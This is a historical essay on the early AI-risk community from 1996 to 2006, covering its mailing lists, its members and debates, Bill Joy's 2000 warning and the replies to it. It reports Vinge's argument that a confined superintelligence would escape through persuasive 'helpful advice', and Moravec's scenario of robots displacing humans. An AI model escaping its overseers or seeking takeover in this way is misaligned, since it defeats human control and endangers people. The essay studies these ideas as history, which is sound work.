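# The early AI-risk community, 1996–2006: its obscurity, its search for credibility and its strategy

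## The mailing lists, the people and what they expected from AI

From about 1996 to 2006, the early AI-risk community was a loose network of people who argued over email about what would happen once machines became more intelligent than humans. Programmers, philosophers, economists and science-fiction writers took part, and a few very small non-profit organisations formed around these discussions. Muehlhauser (2012) writes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that one of the email lists hosted hundreds of discussions in which people first proposed ideas that Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public.

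Scientists and officials mostly paid no attention to the early AI-risk community. Its obscurity may be part of the reason, but some may have known of the community and thought it silly, or thought it sensible and still not responded. To tell which, we need to know something about who its members were and what they wanted. The name "AI risk" makes it rather hard to see what they wanted.

### Transhumanism, the Singularity and seed AI

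The members shared a belief in transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits of lifespan, intellect and body. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley in 1957 and describes the technologies in which later transhumanists placed their hopes. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them, was already for sale. Others were hypothetical, such as uploading, which would copy a human mind into a computer, and molecular nanotechnology, which would build almost anything, including weapons, by placing atoms one at a time.

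Then there was superhuman AI. The argument that it would change everything quickly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, he added, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. (Bostrom's history quotes the passage and stops just before the proviso.)

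Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, called this prospect the "Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come as a computer, a network that "wakes up", a very close coupling of human and machine, or an improved human brain. He expected upheaval because of the speed at which such a mind could work. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection lets animals adapt, because humans can run what-ifs in their heads. Vinge argued that a mind that ran them much faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals, and that our models of the world would then stop working.

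Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He thought confinement would fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also let it escape. He thought a ban would fail too, because economic and military competition would lead someone else to build the machine.

A cruder version of the argument circulated on the lists. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, a letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, started from the rule of thumb that computers double in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research themselves, he reasoned, each doubling takes eighteen *subjective* months, that is, months as the machine lives through them. A machine that runs twice as fast gets through those in nine calendar months, the next one in four and a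 half, and so on:

$$18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + \dots = 36 \text{ months}$$

On paper, then, infinitely many doublings fit into the three years after computers match human researchers. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the premise that research speeds up in exact proportion to the speed of the researcher, which an economist later challenged.

Yudkowsky's own route to the Singularity was what he called a seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a human and improves its own design until it surpasses people. The appeal was that programmers would only have to build something capable of starting this process, not a genius. He was writing about seed AI by 1998. Friendly AI, his name for an AI designed to be benevolent and to stay so while it improves itself, came later, and his long treatment of it, *Creating Friendly AI*, appeared in 2001.

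### From an open list to a closed one

On a 1990s email list, a subscriber sent a message to one address and a server forwarded it to everyone else on the list, who could reply to the whole group in the same way. Anyone could subscribe to an open list. The lists cost almost nothing, required no editor or travel, and let people take part at different hours. This suited people who shared an unusual interest but lived far apart, such as a neuroscience student in Sweden, an economist in Berkeley and a writer in Melbourne. But nothing kept out bad posts or stopped arguments that had run their course. Bostrom, who was there, describes the quality as "varied (putting it mildly)", though he also thinks the best conversations were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

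Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California and changed his surname from O'Connor, launched the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988, before the mailing lists began. The two coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, and his branch of the movement, the Extropians, was at first strongly libertarian. Muehlhauser dates their email list to 1991, and by the mid-1990s many people were first encountering transhumanist ideas there. Bostrom remembers Robin Hanson, an economist, and Anders Sandberg, the student in Sweden, as two of its more thoughtful regulars.

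The public archive is missing roughly the first five years of posts. Muehlhauser reports that subscribers had agreed to keep posts from before 1998 private. When a reader pointed out that the archive went back to 1996, he replied that he had probably got the year wrong.

Yudkowsky appears near the start of the visible record. According to an unsympathetic New Statesman article (2025), he left mainstream schooling after some form of burnout at eleven, discovered transhumanism through Ed Regis's humorous work of reportage *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, and got the idea of the Singularity from Vinge. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives his date of birth as 11 September 1979 and dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996, when he would have been seventeen.

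People also met in person, at conferences run by the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute. Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of molecular nanotechnology, had founded Foresight with Christine Peterson in 1986 to prepare the world for the technology. Foresight's gatherings mattered enough to Yudkowsky that in May 2000 he "rushed out" a new version of his AI design paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in time for one. In early 1998, Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and David Pearce, a British utilitarian who wanted to abolish suffering through neurotechnology, had founded the World Transhumanist Association. They meant it to be a more respectable home for transhumanists, whatever their politics.

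The next list, Singularitarians, grew out of impatience with the Extropians list. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, reported three standing complaints about the older list: it had too little talk of what to do now, nobody on it had the resources to do it, and too many posts were poor. He approved each subscriber to the new list himself, and he wanted announcements, projects and business proposals. Someone could post an article, a reader could respond, and the author could respond to that. Anyone with more to say had to wait a week and write a counter-article of equal quality, or take the argument back to the Extropians. Yudkowsky announced the list on 5 April 1999 and set the launch for 11 April. The charter mistakenly gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", which was a Thursday, and Timelines Wiki repeats the error.

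SL4 carried its first message on 6 February 2000. The letters stand for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of strange futures. In an October 2000 post, *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, he explained that the scale was supposed to measure what a person can take in stride, and complained mildly that nearly everyone used it for what people find fascinating. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an early subscriber, describes SL4 as a split from the Extropians by people who wanted to talk coherently about the most shocking material. The split was amicable. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky invited subscribers to a live discussion on the Extropy Institute's server and thanked the Institute for the loan.

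On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its declared purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The sequence of events that led to it had begun twelve years earlier with a magazine for people enthusiastic about the future.

### The argument over Vinge's Singularity, September 1998

Hanson left a good sample of how well these people argued. He thought conversations about the Singularity wandered so much that no single claim was ever properly examined, so he organised a discussion of Vinge's version alone. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people, including himself, to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and anyone could join in on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. The invitees included Good, the AI researchers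 Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, Drexler and the physicist Freeman Dyson, but none of these five is among the thirteen whose comments Vinge answered.

Most of the thirteen objected to some part of the idea. Bostrom separated it into three claims: that progress becomes extremely fast, that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can predict what follows. He doubted the third, pointing out that if nothing about the world afterwards is knowable, nobody has any reason to try to make it a good one. He guessed that the outcome would depend largely on the builders' values. He accepted that a superintelligence might well devote itself to turning the matter of the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one like that, and he thought unintended values would take "a serious mistake". Later worry about AI rests largely on the thought that this mistake is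 easy to make, but Bostrom gave it only a sentence.

Hanson disputed the argument for an intelligence explosion. It assumes that "make myself one per cent smarter" stays equally hard however smart the engineer becomes, and he saw no reason to believe this, since people pick the easy improvements first. Schooling makes students better at learning, yet its returns diminish. Average IQ scores had risen at a steady pace for a century. Computers had made chip engineers vastly more capable, but chips kept improving at the same rate because the designs also got harder. In economic terms, a faster thinker brings a one-time cut in the cost of some kinds of production, which raises output but does not by itself raise the growth rate. In his post *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson granted that superhuman AI might well appear if our descendants survived for a billion years. But he called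 the idea that it would arrive within decades and then transform itself within a few years "a radical claim few people endorse".

Unlike most people, More was sure that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that anything dramatic would follow. He observed that humans already have human-level intelligence and that their cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. He thought a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower minds, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Sandberg thought it unlikely that one group could race ahead and dominate everyone else, partly because the United States had not been able to use its early lead in nuclear weapons to gain control of everyone else's.

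Yudkowsky had no such reservations. He believed the Singularity was inevitable and good, and if it came to a choice between the Singularity and humanity, he had chosen the Singularity. He argued that he could not work out the ultimate good himself, but that smarter minds could. If moral questions have true answers, those minds would find them and act on them, so programming an AI with goals of one's own choosing would be a dangerous error. He conceded that if morality was not a matter of truth, he "could be suicidally wrong".

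In reply, Vinge said that Yudkowsky's comment resonated strongly with him emotionally, and he took that as a reason to be careful with it. He warned that many successful ideologies, whether or not they were true, had drawn power from combining "this is good" with "this is bound to happen". He expected the transition to be very fast but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. He most feared an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, in which both would take very big risks in the final hours.

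In the open phase Hanson asked what the doubling time in the doubling argument was supposed to depend on. If it depended on all the thinking humanity does, it should have shrunk as population grew, but world population had tripled since 1930 and the doubling times had not shrunk to match. If it depended only on the thinking done in computer research, doubling the number of researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and he did not think anyone expected that. Yudkowsky answered that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback and had never been a technical argument. He then made a prediction supported only by his own confidence, which gave economists little to assess. He thought that, given computing power equal to one human brain and a Manhattan Project, he could have a machine of more than human scientific ability running within five years.

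They also could not agree on what they were discussing. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, objected that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it, so there was little point in studying what Vinge thought. On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two statements, that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if progress continues and that progress after it will be harder to understand than progress before. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" and complained that this amounted to little more than saying that big changes will come when superhumans do. Two days later Yudkowsky, who had turned nineteen during the discussion, posted a parody of the King James Bible in which each man interprets the Singularity in terms of his own profession and nobody changes his mind.

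The individual arguments in the two-week debate were often sharp, and Hanson's would have held up in an academic seminar. But nobody built a model that another participant could test, and the participants did not agree on a definition of the singularity. In 2004 the Singularity Institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, defined it simply as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. This definition left out speed and unpredictability, the two things the debaters had argued over.

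### Hurrying towards AI, away from nanotechnology

The group discussed danger in 1998, but that was hardly what held it together. The most organised faction wanted superhuman AI to arrive sooner. In his 1999 charter, Yudkowsky described Singularitarians as people who want to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He also forbade discussion of whether a future is desirable in principle, and of ethics and morality, except for a brief objection to a specific proposal.

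One reason for the hurry to build AI was fear of nanotechnological weapons. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls arguing about them in 1997 or 1998. Fellow enthusiasts claimed that defence would be easy, with unassailable walls of diamond. He answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. During that argument, he writes, he saw for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake, and he concluded that "we had to run full steam ahead on AI" to have it before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to build AI, so the danger only gave him a new reason to do so.

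He was about twenty-eight when he gave this account of his teenage errors, and such accounts tend to be tidier than the events, but a text from the time supports it. In his comment for Hanson's discussion, he wrote that the threat of nanotechnological war made nuclear annihilation look sane, and that reaching the Singularity quickly through AI would avoid such dangers. Moravec had reasoned similarly in 1988, in a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline. He granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but argued for building them anyway, because a more capable culture has a better chance of surviving plagues, asteroids and other dangers that arise.

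Not everyone was in a hurry. The charter represented only people who had applied to join a list dedicated to hurrying. Hanson, More and Sandberg doubted that the change would be sudden, so they had less reason to rush towards it or dread it, while Vinge dreaded it and thought nobody could stop it. Opinions also changed. According to the SL4 memoir, whether AI would be safe or dangerous by default was an important topic on that list, with Yudkowsky on the side of "dangerous", so he had by then reversed the view he held in 1998. The author wrote the memoir some twenty years later as the story of how AI safety began, so it is told with hindsight.

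The label "AI risk" was also applied in hindsight. Muehlhauser used it for his timeline in 2012, when he was running the Singularity Institute and the subject had become the institute's main work. Timelines Wiki goes further and says that Yudkowsky's writings from 1998 to 2002 laid the groundwork for the problem of aligning AI with human values, although in 1998 he was telling people not to give an AI human goals at all. The old subscribers never settled on one view. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports on an online reunion in January 2026 of More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the artist Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the Extropians list. Its reviewer, a declared enthusiast for AI, remembers Yudkowsky as a former evangelist for superintelligence. Yudkowsky now argued that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, while More stressed the risk of not building it, since everyone is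 already dying of old age.

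## How obscure the community was, and how well known its ideas were

People are obscure if few others have heard of them, whatever those others think of them. Someone who appears on the front page of a newspaper is no longer obscure, but may still lack standing. A person has standing when specialists or officials feel obliged to answer that person's claims.

Far more people had come across the idea that machines might one day surpass and replace humanity than knew of the mailing lists and the small non-profits. An idea can be much better known than the people who work on it. Most people have heard of black holes, for example, but could not name anyone who studies them.

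### Counting the members

The best early count of the Extropians comes from *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British Sunday paper the Observer. It reported that the Extropy Institute had about 360 paid-up members and that another 500 people checked its mailing list. The institute's office was upstairs in Max More's apartment. More admitted that the institute was just scraping by, and the members McClellan met in Los Angeles had gathered to discuss what to do about that.

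Dues would not have raised much money. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) lists dues of $30 a year for Americans, with $5 off for full-time students. At $30 each, 360 members would bring in about $11,000 a year, although the institute also sold back issues and asked for donations. In a much later comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalled that two graduate students with no money had started the institute, and he did not recommend doing it that way.

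According to *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay on the movement, the magazine *Extropy* once had several thousand subscribers. People could buy the magazine without joining the institute, so the membership figure of 360 understates how many people had seen Extropian ideas in print.

Traffic on the mailing list varied so much that a single week is worth little. In one week around the end of May 1994, 21 people posted 24 messages between them and nobody posted more than twice. These numbers survive because a reader forwarded the list's automatic statistics to another mailing list, to tease a former subscriber about how quiet things had become since he left (NetSurfer (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*). Six years later the list was noisy. The archive's index for August 2000, headed simply *Extropians*, has 1,633 messages, or more than fifty a day. (A few subscribers had evidently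 set their computers' clocks wrongly, so the index for that month nominally runs from July 1996 to February 2036.)

The mailing list archive holds about 256,000 messages, but that total makes the early community look bigger than it was, because it covers some twenty years and includes the list that replaced the original one. Roughly 2,000 people wrote about 130,000 messages on the original list over about eight years. That is some 45 messages a day and 65 per author, although on most mailing lists a few regulars write far more than the average and most people post a handful of times. The author count also leaves out everyone who read without posting, and it may count one person with two email addresses twice. SL4, the smaller list on which people discussed superhuman AI most directly, seems to have left no public count of its subscribers.

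By 2005 the World Transhumanist Association was the largest membership body for which a figure exists. Bostrom put it at about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all the work. Many members cared more about ageing or genetic enhancement than about AI, so the figure is only a loose upper limit on how many were thinking about the dangers of superintelligence. The Foresight Institute spent $404,000 in 1997, a large sum by the standards of this circle, but its subject was nanotechnology, so its budget is also a poor measure of interest in AI risk.

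The Singularity Institute was the only organisation whose whole purpose was superhuman AI, and it was tiny. An outsider deciding whether to donate reviewed its tax returns for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI* (2011). For 2002, 2003 and 2004 the institute filed the short version of the return, which was then open only to charities that took in less than $100,000. Its income in each of those years was therefore less than a company might spend on one experienced programmer. It ended 2004 with about $32,000. Its balance a year later is unclear, because its 2005 figures imply about $165,000 but its 2006 return starts from about $95,000. The reviewer suspected that the institute had left some spending out of the 2005 figures.

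Its finances then changed quickly. Between December 2005 and February 2006 one donor matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and those gifts reached the limit. In 2007 three donors gave $323,000 between them.

The staff grew slowly too. Timelines Wiki lists three appointments between the founding in 2000 and the end of 2006: a volunteer coordinator in September 2002, an executive director in March 2004 and an advocacy director a month later. The institute could not accept donations until it had its tax exemption in April 2001. Until 2005 it supported Yudkowsky through research grants, and it first reported a salary for its main officers in 2006. Wikipedia had no article about the institute until April 2004.

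Donor numbers are a somewhat better measure of reach than income, since an organisation with little money can still be famous. According to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, the institute had 4,488 distinct donors from its founding until about 2025. Most of that period came after AI risk had become a familiar topic, so far fewer people must have supported the institute in its first six years.

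These counts understate how well connected the members were. According to the wiki doc.surf, notable members of the Extropians list included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research; the inventor Ray Kurzweil; and Julian Assange, who later started WikiLeaks. Minsky, one of MIT's best-known professors, gave the keynote speech at the Extropians' second conference, in Santa Monica in 1995.

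### What the newspapers told people

The press had also covered the Extropians before 1996. Wired, then the leading magazine of digital culture, ran Ed Regis's feature "Meet the Extropians" in October 1994. McClellan's cover story followed in March 1995, and within a week the Ottawa Citizen reprinted a version of it as *Up, up and away* (McClellan 1995). Together, these publications had far more readers than the mailing list had subscribers.

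McClellan's article presented the movement to those readers as an odd group of Californians, a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". It never mentioned artificial intelligence, let alone any danger from it. He met a man named Jay Prime Positive, who wanted to upload his mind to a computer and then have several bodies, at least one of them female. More explained to McClellan why someone should own the oceans and the air. The group had a special greeting and a handshake that ended with a leap towards the stars. McClellan called Robin Hanson the movement's chief thinker and described his scheme for a market in ideas.

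So the coverage made the Extropians less obscure but did nothing for the argument about superhuman machines. McClellan may have noticed part of the reason. He wrote that he was not sure the Extropians were really too avant-garde for everyone else, because people who spend time in respectable American research laboratories hear scientists trying out the same ideas. Readers interested in those ideas could therefore learn about them without the Extropians, while others could read the coverage just for an amusing story about Los Angeles.

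Journalists knew where to find the group afterwards. In June 1999 Alex Heard, an editor at Wired, asked the mailing list for help with an issue on futurism. His message survives in a subscriber's reply, *Re: Question from Wired magazine* (Lorrey, 1999). Heard wanted to know why nobody yet had personal flying machines, teleporting or head transplants, and when they would arrive. He also listed better computers, but only as one more thing that everybody wanted.

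### The professors' version

The idea also reached bookshops independently of the mailing lists. In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and take control, and depicted life under them in 2050. In 1999 Hans Moravec, founder of a large robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Robot*, and Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

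Moravec noted that when the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot-run industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and drive the price of all three beyond what humans could pay. Taxes on those industries might keep humanity in comfort for a long while, and laws might require the robots to be "nice", but Moravec expected robots to succeed us eventually and did not seem to mind.

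Kurzweil was more hopeful. He thought people would merge with their machines and become nearly immortal. He gave humanity a better than even chance of getting through the dangers on the way, but added that others had always accused him of being an optimist.

These three were established researchers or inventors and wrote for a general audience, so by the end of 1999 the possibility that machines might replace people was hardly obscure. It was harder to find the argument that this would be a disaster and that someone ought to prevent it. Moravec and Kurzweil were both enthusiasts, and the warning came from one of Kurzweil's readers.

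### Bill Joy's warning

Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, then one of the most important computer companies in the world. He had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, an operating system that ran a good deal of the early internet, and had helped create the programming language Java. In the autumn of 1998, he was in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle about whether people would turn into robots. Joy had assumed that such talk was science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of his book, and it worried him.

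*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) was the cover story of Wired's April issue. Joy concentrated on genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which he thought more dangerous than nuclear weapons for two reasons. First, their products could copy themselves, so one germ or machine could become many, while a bomb goes off only once. Second, a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large programme, whereas small groups or even individuals might misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Drexler had described the most extreme case, tiny machines that spread like pollen and consume the biosphere within days.

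His argument about robots had more steps. Until 1999 Joy had expected computer chips to hit physical limits in about 2010. Then a physicist told him that circuits built from individual molecules had become practical, and he concluded that computing power could keep doubling for thirty more years. If it doubles every eighteen months, that gives twenty doublings:

$$2^{30/1.5} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

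A personal computer in 2030 would then be about a million times as powerful as one in 2000, which Joy thought was enough to build the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec described. Once an intelligent robot existed, he wrote, it was only a small step to a robot species that could make evolved copies of itself. Humans might lose the competition in the way Moravec expected, or they might copy their minds into machines, though Joy doubted that anything human would survive the copying.

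The weakest step in the argument is from computing power to intelligence, and Joy was candid about it. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and he had spent twenty years trying to make software reliable without much success. He concluded that engineers overestimate their ability to design things, so if they did build intelligent machines, the results would probably not be what they intended. A sceptic could instead take his experience as evidence that such machines were a long way off. Bostrom had thought in 1998 that a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only through a serious mistake, but Joy had seen serious mistakes throughout his career.

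Joy considered three responses to the danger. He rejected leaving Earth because it would abandon most people, and those who left might take the problem with them. He also rejected defensive shields. Drexler had proposed a sort of immune system of tiny machines to protect the biosphere, but an immune system can attack the body it protects. The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, in which people would agree to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in order to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous.

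Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unconditionally, which led to an international ban in 1972. The Americans had reasoned that such weapons were hard to invent and easy to copy, so inventing them would mainly help future enemies. Joy admitted that his case was harder. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, the same research served good and bad ends, and checking that everybody had stopped would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues, but he never said which research should stop. The precedent was weaker than he made it sound, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

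People paid attention to Joy's article. Karin (2000), the director of a national supercomputing partnership, wrote in July that it was getting a lot of "buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns on CNN. In October a Princeton newspaper was still introducing Joy through his "controversial cover story" (Dixon 2000, *Manifest Technology*). In November the media magazine Brill's Content put Joy on its list of influential people, which made one sceptic, Kilty (2000), curious enough to read the essay. Kilty found it badly disappointing, as described in *Bill Joy's Fears*.

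At least one veteran of these discussions was slightly annoyed: Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, remarked that some people had become aware of the dangers much earlier than 1998, possibly because they "weren't busy building a successful computer company". Joy had read Drexler in the mid-1980s and spoken at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference in 1989, but had then put the subject aside when physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work soon. He was reviving warnings that others had kept up in the meantime, and the warnings became news because of who he was.

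### An afternoon at Stanford

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, famous for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held a symposium at Stanford University on 1 April 2000 on whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100. It was not an April Fools' joke. Kevin Kelly of Wired, who sat on the panel, later insisted in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that the question was serious, and he answered it by examining it word by word, beginning with the year.

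The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, programs that improve their answers by a process modelled on evolution. The panel also included Frank Drake, the astronomer who pioneered the search for signals from other civilisations, and Ralph Merkle of the Foresight Institute. Anyone could attend for free.

The community around the lists was eager to go. A subscriber posted the announcement to the Extropians five days before the event (Zero Powers (2000), in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*). Christine Peterson sent a notice to friends of Foresight, and Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wondered whether people could become collectively capable enough soon enough to deal with such problems, forwarded it to another list (Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*). When the recording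 became available, Foresight praised the event as the best debate on machine intelligence that academia had seen in years (Foresight Institute, *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*), but it was hardly neutral, since one of its own people had been on the panel.

According to the transcript *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, one speaker gave the audience a sobering history of driverless industrial vehicles. Early models followed simple circuits made from a couple of vacuum tubes. By the 1980s, robots with microprocessors could navigate by markers on the walls, but each installation needed a specialist, and sales had been "extremely anemic".

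One subscriber reported that Hofstadter had admitted to stacking the panel, which had nobody from the anti-technology movement and left Joy to represent that whole side. Mike Linksvayer corrected him, saying that Hofstadter had left out people who believe that intelligence requires a biological brain, and that Joy was not one of them (Linksvayer (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*). Searle would have been an obvious choice to represent that view. Nobody on the panel was there to argue that machine intelligence was impossible in principle, as many philosophers thought at the time. Even so, a well-known scholar had led a public discussion at a leading university on almost exactly the question that the mailing lists had been debating for years, though none of the main speakers was there because of the lists.

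### "Count 1, 2, 3 ... a million"

The most substantial reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid's (2000) *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, appeared on 13 April in the business magazine The Industry Standard. John Seely Brown was the chief scientist of Xerox and ran its Palo Alto Research Center, where researchers had developed much of modern personal computing. Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They accused Joy of tunnel vision, arguing that he saw the technology approaching fast but none of the things that would slow it down.

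They reminded readers that in the 1950s enthusiasts expected a small nuclear reactor in every home and pessimists expected annihilation. Both sides considered only the technology, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and international treaties greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetic engineering was a more recent example. It had looked unstoppable a year earlier, but since then consumers had boycotted modified food and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds.

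Brown and Duguid thought Joy was premature about robots. They argued that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense, language or social skills of a five-year-old. They put the general mistake down to futurists' habit of counting "1, 2, 3 ... a million", treating every later step on a path as trivial once somebody has taken the first. They pointed out that Joy had moved from a small protein fragment that copies itself to a species of robots, though many steps lay between the two.

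This was a good description of robots in 2000, but it is now badly out of date. Machines learn, converse and argue well enough that a five-year-old's command of language is no longer an obvious example of what they lack. But Brown and Duguid's wider argument did not depend on that description. They claimed that society responds to new technologies as they arrive, and that Joy's own article was part of the response. Malthus had predicted mass starvation and H. G. Wells had predicted that technology would crush society, and in Brown and Duguid's view both had helped to prevent what they predicted by warning of it.

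The disagreement is over whether society can safely wait to learn from its first big mistake. Some of the forces that slowed nuclear power gained strength after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Consumers could refuse modified food because it was already on the shelves. Joy worried about accidents that would keep spreading once they began, so the public would have to react to a description of the danger before any accident happened. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) partly accepted this, granting that self-replication posed a profound challenge. They still thought that people who looked only at the technology overstated the threats and understated the possible solutions.

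Hardly any of the prominent replies endorsed relinquishment. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, rejected it, arguing that faster chips do not automatically become smarter ones. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) rejected it too, but he shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technology and called Dertouzos short-sighted. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, said that none of what Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec predicted would happen, because society would not spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities.

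### What Joy's fame achieved

On Brown and Duguid's theory, the alarm should have led to action. Three and a half years later, Joy did not think it had. Reiss (2003) interviewed him for Wired shortly after he left Sun, in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*. Joy stood by everything he had written, and wished that the short list of suggestions he later published in the Washington Post had received more attention. He thought that very few of his critics had considered the matter well, and that people did not really want to spend much time on it. He expected nothing to get done on policy under the Bush administration. Reiss suggested to him that a cynic would say the essay had made a noise and got him into an Audi advertisement with the names of two Sun products painted on his face.

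Reiss observed that investors were still investing heavily in all three of the fields Joy had warned about, and Joy replied that they could do so because they would not have to pay for the damage. By 2005, as Bostrom noted, governments and companies worldwide were spending billions of dollars on nanotechnology research. Most of that work had little to do with Drexler's self-replicating machines, and the mainstream of the field was trying to distance itself from him. The dangerous version of nanotechnology did lose support in the laboratories, but because chemists such as the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that it was impossible, not because anyone had relinquished it.

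Joy got some of the conversation he had asked for. He had raised the issues twice at events of the Aspen Institute, which brings together politicians, executives and academics, and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up alongside its work with the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. The American Association for the Advancement of Science reprinted Brown and Duguid's reply for readers interested in science policy, and Kurzweil later testified to Congress about nanotechnology. But in 2003 Joy still mentioned Pugwash only as an example of what scientists should do about the new technologies, as if scientists had not yet started.

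Joy was partly responsible for this himself, because he did surprisingly little with his audience. He wrote two books to follow up the essay and published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he considered unnecessary after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second was about solutions, and he was not satisfied with the ones he had. He told Reiss that the original essay would have been less striking if it had proposed solutions. He was probably right, but without them, even an official who agreed with the whole essay would have had trouble saying what to do next.

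The AI part of the warning also faded. In the 2003 interview Joy talked about epidemics, computer viruses, terrorism and scientists who wanted to publish the genes of dangerous germs. Reiss mentioned robotics once, in a question about investment, and Joy did not discuss it. The attacks of 2001 had drawn attention to one of Joy's themes, small groups with destructive aims, but the attacks did not involve intelligent machines.

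Joy's warning was widely discussed, but it did not get research restrained or an institution built, even though he had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee and some of the officials who might have acted already knew him. This suggests that obscurity was not the only thing that kept the mailing lists from having more effect, though the evidence is one man who asked for something drastic and then went quiet. A wide audience could still have been useful, since a warning that nobody hears cannot work, and a more modest request from someone equally famous might have gone better.

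People on the mailing lists also argued for a different danger from Joy's. Joy worried mainly about self-replication, and he grouped three technologies together because they shared it. The lists' argument was about self-improvement, in which a single program makes itself more intelligent until nobody can control it, without needing to copy itself. This is harder to picture than a plague. Joy took his account of AI from Kurzweil and Moravec's books and never mentioned the possibility of an intelligence explosion, so a reader could accept his whole essay without encountering the idea. He also didn't represent a group, so people could listen to him without first hearing about cryonics or the private ownership of air.

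Unlike the Singularitarians, Joy wanted to slow down. Yudkowsky had posted the first full version of "The Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, and he was still trying to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible when Joy reached his audience that April.

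## Why many who heard the arguments did not engage with them

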